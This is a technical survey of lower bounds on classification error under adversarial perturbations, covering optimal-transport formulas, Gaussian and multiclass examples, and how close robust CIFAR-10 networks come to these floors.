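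The limit is also √d because an adversary who can replace on the order of √d measurements can make one label look like the other. When the noise is standard normal, the distributions of a single measurement under the two labels overlap except for a share of about 0.8c/√d. The adversary can therefore replace about 0.8c√d of the measurements and make the data look as if they came from the other label. With 10,000 measurements and c = 1, this takes about 80 replacements.

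Delgosha and colleagues assume that the classifier knows k and the noise distribution, whose density must be smooth and positive everywhere. The normal distribution meets their conditions. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines truncation with adversarial training. For two normally distributed classes, the resulting classifier's error rate under attack approaches the lowest possible as the number of inputs grows.

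## What is the floor in classification?

Delgosha and colleagues' limit rests on the idea that an adversary can make one class look like the other. The same idea gives the exact floor for any problem with two classes. If the classes lie more than 2r apart, the adversary can never make inputs from both look the same, so the floor is zero. If they are closer or overlap, the floor depends on how much of their probability the adversary can make coincide.

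### The optimal-transport formula

Suppose that each class has probability 1/2 and that the adversary can move any input by a Euclidean distance of up to r. If two points from different classes are at most 2r apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint. The classifier can give the midpoint only one label, so it gets at least one of the two points wrong. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses such pairs to derive a lower bound on the error of every classifier.

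The best bound comes from pairing up the two classes completely. A pairing draws one point from each class jointly, so that each point on its own still follows its class's distribution. Let D be the smallest probability, over all pairings, that the two points lie more than 2r apart. Under the best pairing, the points conflict with probability 1 − D, and in every conflict the classifier gets at least one of them wrong. The error rates on the two classes therefore add up to at least 1 − D, and the floor is at least (1 − D)/2.

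D is an optimal-transport cost, the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability mass. Here the cost per unit of mass is 0 for moves up to distance 2r and 1 for longer moves.

No better lower bound is possible, because some classifier reaches this one or comes arbitrarily close. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, gave a short proof based on Strassen's theorem, which states that D is also the largest value of

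P₁(S) − P₀(points within 2r of S)

over all closed sets S, where P₁ and P₀ are probabilities under class 1 and class 0. Choose an S that attains this value or nearly does. Let the classifier return 1 within distance r of S and 0 everywhere else. An input from class 1 that starts in S stays within r of S, so its label is correct. An input from class 0 that starts more than 2r from S stays more than r away, so its label is correct too. Errors can occur only on the remaining inputs, whose total probability is

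½ [1 − P₁(S) + P₀(points within 2r of S)] = (1 − D)/2.

The two bounds agree, so

floor = (1 − D)/2.

At r = 0, two points conflict only if they are identical. D is then the total variation distance between the classes, which is 1 minus the area under both densities. The formula gives half of that area. This is the ordinary Bayes error, the error rate of a classifier that always picks the more probable label.

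Bhagoji and colleagues prove the formula for perturbation sets of almost any shape. Two points x and z conflict whenever A(x) and A(z) share a point. For an l_∞ ball of radius ρ, this happens when x and z differ by at most 2ρ in every coordinate. On a line, an adversary who can raise an input by up to 2r but not lower it creates the same conflicts as one who can shift it by up to r in either direction, so a known bias does not raise the floor in classification either.

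*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) showed that in Euclidean space, D is also the smallest total variation distance that the adversary can achieve by moving every input by at most r. The floor is therefore the Bayes error for the two altered distributions that are hardest to tell apart. The paper also extended the formula to classes with unequal probabilities. In general, the floor is the largest amount of probability in one class that the adversary can match with the same amount in the other, using only conflicting pairs. It never exceeds the probability of the rarer class, because a classifier can always return the more common label.

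### A matching example

Suppose that one class has points at 0 and 5, the other has points at 0.8 and 9, all four are equally likely, and r = 0.5. Two points conflict if they are at most 1 apart, so only 0 and 0.8 conflict. The best pairing matches 0 with 0.8 and 5 with 9. Half of its pairs are more than 1 apart, so D = 1/2 and the floor is 1/4. At least one of the four points must receive the wrong label. A classifier that puts everything below 7 in the first class errs only at 0.8.

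| Perturbation size r | Conflicts in the best pairing | Floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.4 | none | 0 |
| from 0.4 to just below 2 | 0 with 0.8 | 1/4 |
| 2 or more | 0 with 0.8, 5 with 9 | 1/2 |

The floor depends on how many points the learner must give up to remove every conflict, not on the total number of conflicts. If ten points of one class lie close to a single point of the other, there are ten conflicts, but the learner can resolve them all by giving up the single point. For finite sets of equally likely points, the formula is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory, by which the smallest number of points the learner must give up equals the largest number of conflicting pairs with no point in common. A computer can find this number efficiently, and Bhagoji and colleagues used it to calculate floors for image datasets.

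The same method works for continuous inputs. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the label change from 0 to 1 at 1/2, like the jump in the regression example. For r up to 1/4, match each input x within 2r below the boundary with the input x + 2r above the boundary. The matched inputs on each side have probability 2r, so the floor is at least 2r. The true rule reaches this bound, because the adversary can change its output only when X lies within r of the boundary.

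At r = 0.02, the classification floor is therefore 4%, while the floor on average squared error for the same jump was 0.02. The regression predictor could return 1/2 near the jump and have a squared error of 1/4, but a classifier that guesses at random there is wrong half the time.

These results require the limit r to hold for each input separately. If r limited only the average distance, an adversary could move some inputs farther than r by moving others less. Suppose one class is uniform between 0 and 1, the other is always at 0, and r = 3/8. With a separate limit for each input, the adversary can match only the 75% of the first class that lies below 0.75, so the floor is 37.5%. With an average limit, it can move both inputs in every pair to their midpoint, which takes an average move of only 1/4, and the floor rises to 50%. Pydi and Jog use the same two distributions to make this point,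 but they give a floor of 37.5% for a separate limit of r = 3/4, where their own theorem gives 50%.

### Two Gaussian classes

Let the classes follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same standard deviation σ. The adversary can shift every input by r towards the other class, which reduces the distance between each mean and zero to |μ| − r. No classifier can have a lower error than the Bayes error of these shifted distributions. The classifier that returns the sign of the input (for positive μ) has exactly this error under attack, so for r up to |μ|

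floor = Φ(−(|μ| − r)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At r = |μ| the classes coincide and the floor is 50%. It stays there for larger r, because a constant answer is wrong only half the time. The table uses |μ|/σ = 2.

| r/σ | Floor | Error of the sign classifier under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
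| 3 | 50% | 84.1% |

The same formula holds in any number of dimensions, with |μ| as the Euclidean length of the mean, if the attack is l_2 and the noise is independent across coordinates with equal variance. Estimating μ and σ from data adds error.

Bhagoji and colleagues solved the problem for any covariance matrix and any closed, convex perturbation set that is symmetric about zero and allows some movement in every direction. The adversary's best strategy is still to add one fixed shift to each class, chosen to bring the centres as close together as possible relative to the noise. Under an l_∞ attack of radius ρ with independent noise, this shift moves each coordinate of the mean towards zero by ρ. Coordinates of the mean that are smaller than ρ in absolute value move all the way to zero, so they no longer help to distinguish the classes.

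Consider 301 inputs with noise of standard deviation σ. The first has mean σ and the other 300 have mean 0.1σ, so the mean vector has length 2σ. Let ρ = 0.1σ.

| Classifier | Error without an attack | Error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best without an attack (uses all inputs) | 2.3% | 32.6% |
| Best under attack (uses only the first input) | 15.9% | 18.4% |

The 300 weak inputs together hold most of the information about the label, but the adversary can cancel each of them. Neither classifier is best in both columns, so the learner has to choose between robustness and accuracy on clean inputs. The two goals do not conflict when the perturbation set has the same shape as the noise distribution, as with an l_2 attack and equal, independent noise.

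The best boundary can also move when the classes have different spreads. Pydi and Jog derived the optimal classifier for two normal distributions with any means and variances. When both have mean 0 and their standard deviations are 1 and 2, the best ordinary rule assigns an input to the wider class if it lies more than 1.36 from zero, and its error is 33.9%. At r = 0.5, the best cutoff is 2.35 and the floor is 45.5%. Keeping the cutoff at 1.36 gives an error of 51.9%, which is worse than guessing.

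For small r, the cutoff in this example moves by about 1.67r. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves more generally that the optimal robust boundary lies within a distance of order r of the Bayes boundary. The theorem requires that the Bayes boundary be sufficiently smooth and that the densities satisfy a condition that makes the Bayes classifier unique in a stable way.

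In high dimensions, the increase in Gaussian error under an l_2 attack comes from a very small share of shifts. A random shift of size r is nearly perpendicular to μ and changes the distance to the boundary by only about r/√d. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies a weaker requirement, under which an input counts as an error only if the classifier gets it wrong under more than a fixed share of the shifts. For any positive share up to one half, the gap between this error and the Bayes error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. With d = 3,072, |μ|/σ = 2 and r = σ, the paper's formula gives an error of about 2.5% when the worst 1% of shifts are ignored, compared with 15.9% for a worst-case adversary. The weaker requirement suits random disturbances, but an adversary who knows the classifier can choose one of the rare harmful shifts.

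### More than two classes

With three or more classes, looking at pairs of classes is no longer enough to find the floor, because the adversary may be able to move points from several classes to the same place. Suppose that three equally likely classes each consist of one point, that these points are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and that r = 1.

| Side of the triangle | What the adversary can make coincide | Floor |
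| --- | --- | --- |
| up to 1.73 | all three points | 2/3 |
| from 1.73 to 2 | any two points, but not all three | 1/2 |
| above 2 | nothing | 0 |

In the middle row, only a classifier that randomises can reach the floor. At any input the adversary could have reached from either of two points, it returns each point's label with probability 1/2, so it labels every class correctly at least half the time. No classifier can do better when the adversary moves each point towards one of the other two at random. A classifier that always gives the same label to the same input has an error of 2/3. To classify a point correctly under every shift, it must give that point's label to the whole disc of radius 1 around the point. Each pair of discs overlaps, so it can do this for only one class.

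García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, allow randomised classifiers partly for this reason. They link the problem to multimarginal optimal transport, which matches several distributions at once instead of two. The adversary forms groups with at most one point from each class, rather than conflicting pairs, and moves each group to a single place, where the classifier can get at most one member right on average. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends this work to losses other than the error rate.

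A tiny change in the data can alter the floor considerably. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a three-class example in which the floor falls from 2/3 to 1/3 as soon as one class moves slightly away from the others. The triangle's floor also drops suddenly, at side lengths of 1.73 and 2. With two classes that are each a single point, the floor is 1/2 when the points are exactly 2r apart and zero when they are any farther apart.

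### Whether any classifier attains the floor

Classifiers can get arbitrarily close to the floor, but there may be no classifier that reaches it. The risk of a given classifier is also sometimes undefined, because the set of inputs from which the adversary can reach a wrongly labelled point may be too irregular to have a probability in the usual (Borel) sense. This can happen even if the regions the classifier assigns to each label are regular.

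In a 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog resolved both problems for two classes in Euclidean space. They proved that the risk is well defined for all the regions one would normally consider and that some classifier attains the floor. They also proved that a single pair of altered distributions is the adversary's best choice even if the adversary has to commit before the learner does. No classifier, random or not, beats the Bayes error for that pair, so randomising cannot help the learner with two classes. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) had shown that an optimal deterministic classifier exists if the classes are far enough apart, but had left open exactly when randomising is necessary.

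In more general spaces, Pydi and Jog proved only that some classifiers come arbitrarily close to the floor. García Trillos and colleagues proved that optimal classifiers with Borel measurable regions or label probabilities exist for any finite number of classes. Their proof covers both shifts of at most r and shifts strictly smaller than r. It requires the input space to meet a compactness condition, as Euclidean space does.

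### How ordinary errors spread

Another group of results starts from a classifier's ordinary errors. In many high-dimensional distributions, almost every input lies close to any set of moderate probability. If a classifier makes errors on such a set, the adversary can turn almost any input into an error with a small perturbation. Gilmer, Mahloujifar and their co-authors published results of this kind from 2018 on, as did Diochnos and colleagues for random bit strings.

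For standard normal inputs, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes this precise. If a classifier errs on a set of probability p, the set of inputs within distance r of an error has probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For an ordinary error of 1%, this is 9% at r = 1, 50% at r = 2.33 and 95% at r = 4. With 3,072 inputs, a shift of 4 is only about 7% of a typical input vector's length. Lowering the ordinary error to one in a million reduces the bound at r = 4 to 23%. If the ordinary error is zero, the bound is zero for every r.

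Isoperimetry therefore limits robustness only when the ordinary error is positive. If more data or a better method can remove the ordinary error, the bound describes estimation error and implies no floor. For example, Gilmer et al. studied two classes that lie on concentric spheres. Suppose the spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii 1 and 1.5. At r = 0.21 the floor is zero, because the classes are 0.5 apart. But if a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, about 99% of that sphere lies within 0.21 of an error.

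When the classes overlap, some ordinary error is unavoidable, and the same expansion does contribute to a floor. In the two-Gaussian example, the unavoidable error on each class is 2.3%. Expanding the error region by one standard deviation raises this to 15.9%, which equals the floor at r = σ.

The transport formula can give a positive floor even when the ordinary error is zero. In the matching example, a classifier can label all four points correctly when there is no attack, so isoperimetry gives no bound, but the floor at r = 0.5 is 25%. Bhagoji and colleagues note this advantage and that their bound applies at every r, whereas the expansion bounds they compare it with are informative only above some threshold. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines the two approaches to get explicit bounds for the best possible classifier in high dimensions.

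### Attacks that keep the true label

Under the usual adversarial risk, the adversary can move an input across the true boundary while the original label still counts as correct. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, instead study consistent attacks, which change the classifier's answer but not the true score, the quantity that determines the probability of each label.

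Under this restriction, the adversary does not increase the unavoidable error. Two inputs can lead to the same altered input only if their true scores are equal, so the true classifier gives the same answer before and after every allowed shift. The floor is zero if the score determines the label, and the ordinary Bayes error if labels are noisy. This holds even when the classes touch and the usual floor is positive.

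Vilucchio and colleagues work out when a learned linear classifier is vulnerable. Let the true score be θ·x and let the learned classifier return the sign of w·x. A consistent shift must be at right angles to θ, so it can exploit only the part of w at right angles to θ. An l_2 attack of size r succeeds if r times the length of that part is at least |w·x|. Let m be the correlation between w and θ. For standard normal inputs, the probability that a consistent attack exists is

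2Φ(r√(1 − m²)) − 1.

| Correlation m | Inputs open to a consistent attack, r = 1 | Inputs open to any attack, r = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 34% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 11% | 68% |
| 1 | 0% | 68% |

The last column does not depend on m, because an unrestricted adversary can change even the true classifier's answer at 68% of inputs. Without label noise, a consistent attack of size r causes the same error as an unrestricted attack of size r√(1 − m²). At m = 0.99, a consistent attack of size 1 causes the same error as an unrestricted attack of size 0.14.

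With a finite number of observations per dimension, even the best estimator generally has m below 1, so some consistent attacks remain. These attacks, which Vilucchio and colleagues call an irreducible statistical phenomenon, are irreducible only at a fixed ratio n/d. As the ratio grows, the best estimator's ordinary error falls in proportion to d/n and m approaches 1, so the error they cause is estimation error and not a floor. If the true coefficients are sparse or take only certain discrete values, an estimator may recover θ exactly above some finite ratio, making consistent attacks impossible.

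Keeping the score unchanged is a stricter condition than keeping the label unchanged, because an adversary who only has to keep the true label could also move an input closer to the true boundary without crossing it. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat the consistent error as a lower bound on the harm from label-preserving attacks and the usual adversarial risk as an upper bound. When the score determines the label, label-preserving attacks also have a floor of zero, because they never change the true classifier's answer.

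## How close do trained image classifiers come to the floor?

On the most common benchmark, the most robust networks misclassify about a quarter of test images under attack, while floors computed from the same images are zero. The true floor probably lies in between, because no network's error can be lower than the true floor, and a floor computed from a limited number of images tends to be too low.

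The benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, horses and ships. In the usual test, the adversary may change each of an image's 3,072 inputs by up to 8/255. This is the l_∞ attack used in earlier examples.

### Floors computed from images

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the optimal-transport formula to real data by treating 2,000 training images from each of two classes as the whole population. They measured the distance between every two images from different classes, marked the pairs close enough to conflict, and solved the resulting matching problem. For cats and horses in CIFAR-10, the floor stayed at zero up to an l_∞ radius of about 0.2, more than six times 8/255. For two handwritten digits from MNIST, it stayed at or near zero until the radius reached 0.5, where the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

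Under l_2 attacks, the floors became positive at large r, and adversarially trained networks had higher errors than the floor on the same images. Training stopped converging beyond r = 3.8 on MNIST and r = 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The two CIFAR-10 classes are farther apart than the two MNIST digits, and their floor reaches 50% only at a much larger r, so a wide gap between classes does not make robust training easy.

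In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched whole datasets for the closest images with different labels. The table gives l_∞ distances. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains larger photographs from some ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Largest distance at which images conflict | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair between test and training sets |
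| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The conflict distance is twice the usual attack radius. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels are more than three times that distance apart, so the floor for the training set is exactly zero. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few very noisy images and some duplicates with contradictory labels, which conflict at any radius.

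Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, computed l_2 floors for all ten classes together. In the CIFAR-10 training set at r = 3, they found about 3 million groups of three images that all conflict at once, like the corners of the earlier triangle, and 10 million such groups of four. Including these groups did not change the floor computed from pairs alone. García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, also found that an algorithm can safely ignore the larger groups. For CIFAR-10 at r = 4, Dai and colleagues' computation took about three minutes with pairs, nearly three hours with groups of three, and more than a day with groups of four.

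For CIFAR-10 the floor was zero at r = 1 and r = 2. The r = 2 result also covers the usual l_∞ test, which moves an image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74. The best certified networks were proven to have errors of at most 60% at r = 1 and 80% at r = 2 under any allowed shift. Their true errors may be lower, because such proofs often overestimate the error.

### What a finite sample misses

The floor for all the images that could occur may be above zero even if the floor for these images is zero. The best classifier for the whole population has an average error on random samples equal to the population floor. The computed floor is the error of the best classifier for one particular sample, so it is never higher than the population-best classifier's error on that sample. Computed floors are therefore, on average, equal to or below the population floor.

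In high dimensions, the computed floor can be far below the true one. In the earlier example of two normal classes with means 2σ from zero, the floor at r = σ is 15.9% in any number of dimensions. But if we draw 25,000 points from each class in 3,072 dimensions, even the closest two points from different classes will almost certainly be more than 70σ apart, because small differences in thousands of coordinates add up. The computed floor is then zero up to r = 35σ, although the true floor is 50% from r = 2σ onwards.

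Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so image datasets should be less extreme than this. But Dai and colleagues' floors for the digits 1, 4 and 7 in MNIST show that sample size still matters.

| r | Floor with 1,000 images per digit | Floor with the full training set (about 6,000 per digit) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.20% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.93% | 2.60% |
| 3 | 8.77% | 10.98% |
| 3.5 | 22.83% | 25.87% |

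The larger sample gives a higher floor in every row, and at r = 2 the floor more than doubles. Two sample sizes are too few to show how much higher the population floor is.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distributions. They argue that close images from different classes must be rare because they found none between the test and training sets. This is good evidence that such pairs are rare, but an image is vulnerable if any possible image from another class is close enough, even one outside the dataset. In the normal example, no test point would be near a training point from the other class either.

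Separation also doesn't guarantee that a network can learn a robust classifier. Yang and colleagues prove that one exists for separated classes, namely the classifier that assigns each input to the class with the closest member. But finding the closest member requires access to every image that could occur. If only the training images are available, a new photograph of a cat may be closer to a horse in the training set than to any cat in it.

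### Estimates from ambiguous images

Another approach is to estimate how much the classes overlap. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected many people's labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) combines these labels with the argument that an adversary can push inputs into a classifier's existing errors. It assumes that these errors fall mostly on images with uncertain labels, which gives a different limit from the one for arbitrary error regions. Some of the most uncertain images appear to be mislabeled in CIFAR-10. Like other limits of this type, the estimate depends on the assumed rate of ordinary error, and the best classifiers now make almost no errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

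*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* gives a much higher floor. It estimates the Bayes error of the altered distribution and concludes that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%, which would mean an error floor of about 32.5%. The best method of 2023 reached 62.84% certified accuracy. The sampled images do not overlap, so any such estimate has to assume how each class fills the space between them.

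This estimate is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the best networks, which classify more than 73% of test images correctly under l_∞ attacks of 8/255. A classifier that withstands those attacks also withstands smaller ones, so if the bound is meant for l_∞ attacks of 8/255 or less, either the bound is too strict or the attacks used in testing miss many errors.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers classifiers that need to withstand most perturbations, but not all. Bayes error still limits their accuracy, but the lower bound on their error is the Bayes error for a worst-case attack with a much smaller radius.

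### The best trained networks

Researchers compare robust networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 networks on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) first. That network classifies 73.71% of test images correctly under attack and 93.68% without one. Two networks from 2023 had reached 70.69% and 71.07% under attack. The leaderboard does not cover every network, so a better one may exist.

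The network's error of 26.3% is also a rough upper limit on the floor. With 10,000 test images, chance could change this figure by only about half a percentage point either way. AutoAttack is a larger source of uncertainty because it may miss shifts that would fool the network, in which case the true error is higher.

### A predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how much further larger networks and more data could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million artificial images that imitate CIFAR-10. The images came from seven versions of image generators, which differed in quality. Their main formula was

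loss = L₀ + A/N^a + B/n^b,

where N is the number of parameters, n is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. L₀ and B also depend on image quality. The formula resembles the sums in the regression theory, with L₀ in place of the floor.

The formula's basic constants were fitted to 40 training runs with the best generator, and the effect of image quality was fitted using three other generators. The formula then accurately predicted losses for two generators left out of the fit. A more complex formula gave a similar L₀ for perfect artificial images, 0.52 instead of 0.48.

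Bartoldson and colleagues used the TRADES objective as the loss in these fits, then converted it into accuracy under attack. With perfect artificial images and unlimited computing power, the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. They estimated that human accuracy on attacked images is about the same, and that a network would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach it, compared with just over 10²¹ for training the record network.

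The plateau, L₀, may be higher than the floor, because it includes every error that would remain with larger networks and more images, even errors that a different training method or type of network could remove. If the prediction is right, the floor is at most about 10%. But the prediction extends the curve to about a billion times the computing power of the record network, and small errors in the fitted exponents could change L₀ considerably.

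### Evidence for a true floor

To find out why the predicted accuracy stops short of 100%, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that the record network misclassified under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label them. If they all would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46% and GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

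Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning that the original label no longer fitted. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, often because the attack had made an object of another class appear. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

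Altered images that look like another class are expected if the floor is above zero, but they do not show how high it is. Such an image raises the floor only if the adversary could also produce it from a genuine image of the other class, and if such genuine images are reasonably common. The study did not measure this. Human accuracy is also an imperfect guide to the floor, because the attacks targeted the network rather than people, and a classifier might use details that people overlook. The close match between the predicted plateau and human accuracy may be partly a coincidence, especially with only three people.

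Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The proposal resembles the rule that attacks must preserve the true label, under which the floor is zero if the image determines the label. The network still misclassifies 1,902 images judged valid, or 19% of the full test set. A true floor is less likely to explain those errors.

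### Evidence for too little data or computing power

Robust networks classify attacked images much more accurately when the images come from the training set than when they are new. Yang and colleagues found this gap for the three most robust methods they tested, which suggests that the networks had too little data or used it poorly. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap for two of the three methods.

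The record network also supports this explanation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 500 million images and used more computing power than the earlier record-holders. But the gain was only about three percentage points, and their formula predicts that each further point will take more computing power than the last.

A robust classifier may also exist without being learnable from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size there is a family of distributions with three properties:

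- for each distribution, some classifier is 100% accurate under attack;
- a learner can find a linear classifier that is 100% accurate without an attack;
- no learning method averages 51% or more under attack across the family.

In the proof, the sign of one input always gives the label, so a learner can easily find a rule that works on clean data. That rule must fail under attack, and the data contain too little information to find a robust one. The theorem shows that even when the floor is zero, a classifier can have excellent accuracy on clean data and very poor robust accuracy, but it does not show that this is the case for CIFAR-10.

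### Evidence for unsuitable training

Errors on the training images are the clearest evidence against current training methods, because the floor can be computed for those images and the network was trained on them with their labels. Dai and colleagues used TRADES to train a network on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. At an l_2 radius where the floor was close to zero, the network's error under attack was about 60%, compared with 67% for random guessing. Larger networks did noticeably better only at r = 1, the smallest radius in that comparison. At r = 3, leaving out the images that even the best possible classifier could not reliably get right raised the error from 57% to 64%.

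These radii are larger than the 0.5 used in the usual l_2 test, so the experiment does not show how much of the gap on standard benchmarks comes from training. A perfect fit to the training images also would not guarantee good results on new ones, because fitting noisy data exactly can make those results worse.

Part of the problem may be that networks are usually trained to minimise cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, rather than the error rate. These two goals can require different answers. Suppose that one image conflicts with ten from another class, and all are equally likely. To minimise errors, a classifier should give the single image's correct label a probability of 0, but to minimise cross-entropy, it should give that label a probability of 1/11.

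Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) computed the lowest possible cross-entropy for two-class problems from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*. Trained networks came closer to this optimum than to the lowest possible error rate, but they still fell short at larger attack sizes. The choice of loss therefore explains only part of the gap. Changing the architecture helped training converge. Training on the optimal probabilities instead of the original labels also helped at some attack sizes.

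At the usual attack size, Bartoldson and colleagues also found that training for earlier record-setting networks had used computing power inefficiently. With the same training budget as the network that reached 70.69%, they trained one with less than a third as many parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%.

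## Does a larger perturbation set also raise the amount of data needed?

For the worst function in a Hölder class, a larger perturbation set raises the error floor but does not change the order of the estimation error. In a particular problem, a larger set can also raise the amount of data needed. Linear regression gave a mild example, in which a small error in the coefficients raised the risk about 27 times as much under attack as without one. The effect can be much larger in classification, but bounds that take the worst case over all distributions do not show it.

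### One example or many

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two equally likely Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ and independent noise of standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The vector θ has length √d (for example, every entry could be 1 or −1), and σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4).

Without an adversary, one labelled example is enough to achieve an error of at most 1% with high probability. The learner multiplies the input by its label (1 or −1) to get a vector w, and classifies new inputs by the sign of w·x. Each entry of w is mostly noise with a slight bias in the right direction, but w·x combines these biases over many coordinates, which makes the classifier accurate.

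When the adversary can change every coordinate by up to ρ, one example still suffices for ρ up to ¼·d^(−1/4). For larger ρ, up to 1/4, the learner can keep the error under attack to at most 1% by averaging the vectors from n examples, where n is of order ρ²√d. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can do much better. They drew the entries of θ from a standard normal distribution and set σ to a constant times d^(1/4). Any learner with fewer than about ρ²√d/log d examples then has an expected error of almost 50% under attack. For a fixed ρ, robust learning therefore needs on the order of √d times as much data, up to a logarithmic factor.

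This gap comes from the learner's uncertainty about θ, not from the floor. The true means are so far apart relative to the noise that a classifier built from the true θ would almost never err, even under attack. But after a few examples, the learner's best estimate of each entry of θ is still close to zero. If no entry of the estimate exceeds ρ, the adversary can shift inputs from both classes so that, given the training data, they have the same distribution. The adversary could not cancel the true means this way, because their entries are mostly larger than ρ. The adversary needs only the training data to choose these two shifts, and the same shifts work against every classifier.

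In practice, the size of the gap depends on constants. The table shows how many examples the averaging method needs when the entries of θ are 1 or −1, σ = d^(1/4)/2 and ρ = 1/4. Without an attack, one example is enough for an error below 0.01% in every row.

| Inputs d | Error under attack after one example | Examples for an error below 1% under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 53% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 15 |
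| 100,000,000 | nearly 100% | 117 |

The number of examples grows roughly like √d only when d is very large, and at 10,000 inputs the gap is a factor of three. The lower bound is weaker still. For 100 million inputs and the same noise, it puts the average error of every method at 48% or more with four examples, but at only about 6% or more with five. Some method might therefore need far fewer than 117. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) also cites later work in which unlabelled inputs make up for the missing examples, so that robust learning needs no more labelled data than ordinary learning.

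The gap also depends on the distribution. In a second model from Schmidt and colleagues, every input coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches a fixed pattern for its class slightly more than half the time. One example again suffices without an attack, and linear classifiers again need many more under attack. But if ρ is below 1, rounding each coordinate of the altered input to 1 or −1 recovers the original exactly, so a learner that rounds first needs only one example even under attack.

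Their experiments with neural networks are consistent with this. On MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, a rounding step at the start of the network greatly reduced the amount of data needed for robustness. It made no clear difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, with more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off at a much smaller training set than accuracy under attack did. The experiments used the training methods of 2018, so they don't show how much data a better learner would need.

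### How excess risk grows with the attack

Dan and colleagues worked out the excess adversarial risk for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ. The covariance matrix may be unknown, and the adversary may use any closed, convex set of shifts that is symmetric about zero. Let S be the distance between the two means after the adversary has brought them as close together as it can, measured in standard deviations of the noise. For an l_2 attack and independent noise of equal variance,

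S = 2(|μ| − r)/σ.

The floor found earlier for Gaussian classes is Φ(−S/2). If S is bounded away from zero, the smallest excess risk that a learner can guarantee is of order

exp(−S²/8) · d/n,

up to a factor between 1/S and S. A larger perturbation set therefore leaves the dependence on d/n alone but increases the quantity that multiplies it. With |μ|/σ = 2:

| r/σ | S | Floor | exp(−S²/8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
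| 0 | 4 | 2.3% | 0.135 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6.7% | 0.325 |
| 1 | 2 | 15.9% | 0.607 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 30.9% | 0.882 |

Increasing r from 0 to σ multiplies the exponential factor by about 4.5, so the learner needs roughly 4.5 times as much data to reach the same excess risk. That figure is uncertain because of the other factor. Over this range, the proven upper bound rises 2.2-fold and the lower bound rises 9-fold.

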